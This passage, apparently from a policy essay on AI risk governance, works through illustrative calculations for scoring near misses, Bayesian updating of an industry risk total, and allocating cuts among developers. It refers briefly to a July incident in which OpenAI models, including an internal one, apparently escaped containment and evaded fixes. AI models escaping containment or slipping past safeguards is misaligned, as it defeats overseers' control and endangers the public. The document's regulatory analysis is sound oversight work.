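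Suppose an assessor gives the models a 5% chance of going on to spread widely, a 20% chance that nobody would have stopped them in time, and a 10% chance that the damage would then have been catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.1%. One such incident every four years across the industry would alone add 250 in a million to the yearly risk, two and a half times the illustrative ceiling of 100 in a million. For a more capable model, the chances of wide spread and of catastrophic damage might both be 50%, which would raise the score to 5%. An assessor should therefore calculate one score for the model involved and another for its likely successor.

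Precursor analysis also depends on companies reporting events that did little harm. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to report only a short list of events, such as ten deaths or a loss of control, and only if they happen outside structured testing. The July incident began in a test, so a company might not have to report a similar one.

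### How one near miss changes an estimate

A near miss should also change the estimate of the total. Suppose the industry has a 1% chance of a serious near miss each year if the account is right, and a 40% chance if the account has missed something important. In either case, one serious near miss in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is 0.01% if the account is right and 0.4% if it is wrong. The assessor starts out 99% confident that the account is right.

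A near miss is 40 times as likely if the account is wrong as if it is right. After a near miss, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds that the account is wrong by 40, from 1:99 to 40:99.

| Illustrative update | Chance that the account is wrong | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 0.014% |
| After a quiet year | 0.6% | 0.012% |
| After a year with a serious near miss | 29% | 0.12% |

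One near miss makes the estimated risk almost nine times as high, while a quiet year lowers it by only about a tenth. The assessor would need eight quiet years after the near miss to regain their original confidence.

The result depends on the assessor's initial doubt. If that doubt were 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would rise to only about 0.025%. With no doubt at all, the estimate would stay at 0.01% after any number of near misses.

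A company's fix for the problem can justify a lower estimate only after someone has tested it. OpenAI's fixes in early July did not keep the models contained. Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY method would continually compare a single AI system's behaviour with predictions and revise its estimated risk after a surprise.

### Signs that an account is failing

Some problems are visible without recalculating anything:

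- The estimates cluster just under the limit. If eight developers' risks were spread evenly between zero and their shares, the chance that all eight would fall in the top tenth is 1 in 100 million. There can be an innocent explanation, since a company may add safeguards only until it meets the limit. Reviewers should check whether the safeguards changed or only the assumptions.
- The total stays the same after a serious incident. Either the assessors had fully expected the incident, in which case they can show where they listed it, or they have ignored it.
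- Some firms are missing, which makes the total only a minimum.
- The account leaves out internal use. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was one that OpenAI never intended to release, so a total limited to public products would have given it a risk of zero.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could look for the last problem directly.

### When the total exceeds the ceiling

Nuclear regulators respond to poor performance in stages. For 2025, the NRC placed five of 95 American reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which means extra inspections and corrective action (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). But the NRC judges each reactor separately, so this precedent doesn't show which company should cut its risk first when a combined total is too high.

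Suppose each of the eight developers has a share of 7.5 in a million. After a near miss, reviewers raise one developer's estimate to 60 and another's to 15. Attacks that combine models add 7.5.

| Illustrative risk, in a million | First developer | Second developer | Each of the other six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cuts | 60 | 15 | 7.5 | 127.5 |
| All eight cut by 23% | 46 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 100 |
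| Those over their share return to it | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 |

The developers that exceed their shares should cut their risk first, starting with the one furthest over. An equal percentage cut would make six careful companies compensate for the others' excess, and the first developer would still be at six times its share. If the near miss revealed a weakness common to all eight, reviewers should raise every estimate, and all eight would have to cut their risk.

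Sometimes the total risk is too high even though every developer is within its share, for example because attacks that combine models are more dangerous than expected. The regulator should then shrink all the shares. It should also stop new open-weight releases before it restricts hosted models, because open-weight releases can't be undone.

While reviewers check the figures, developers that exceed their shares should not start larger training runs, release new models or expand internal use. Otherwise they would have a reason to prolong the dispute. OpenAI's pause after the July incident shows that companies can act quickly if they have to. Only the government that set the ceiling should be able to raise it.

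Such consequences give companies a reason to hide near misses. The regulator should therefore punish concealment much more severely than the incident, and should not fine a company for an incident it reports promptly. The company would still have to reduce its risk. Because a few months without an incident are almost no evidence that it has done so, the regulator should lift the restrictions only after outside testers have tried repeatedly to get past the repaired safeguards and failed.
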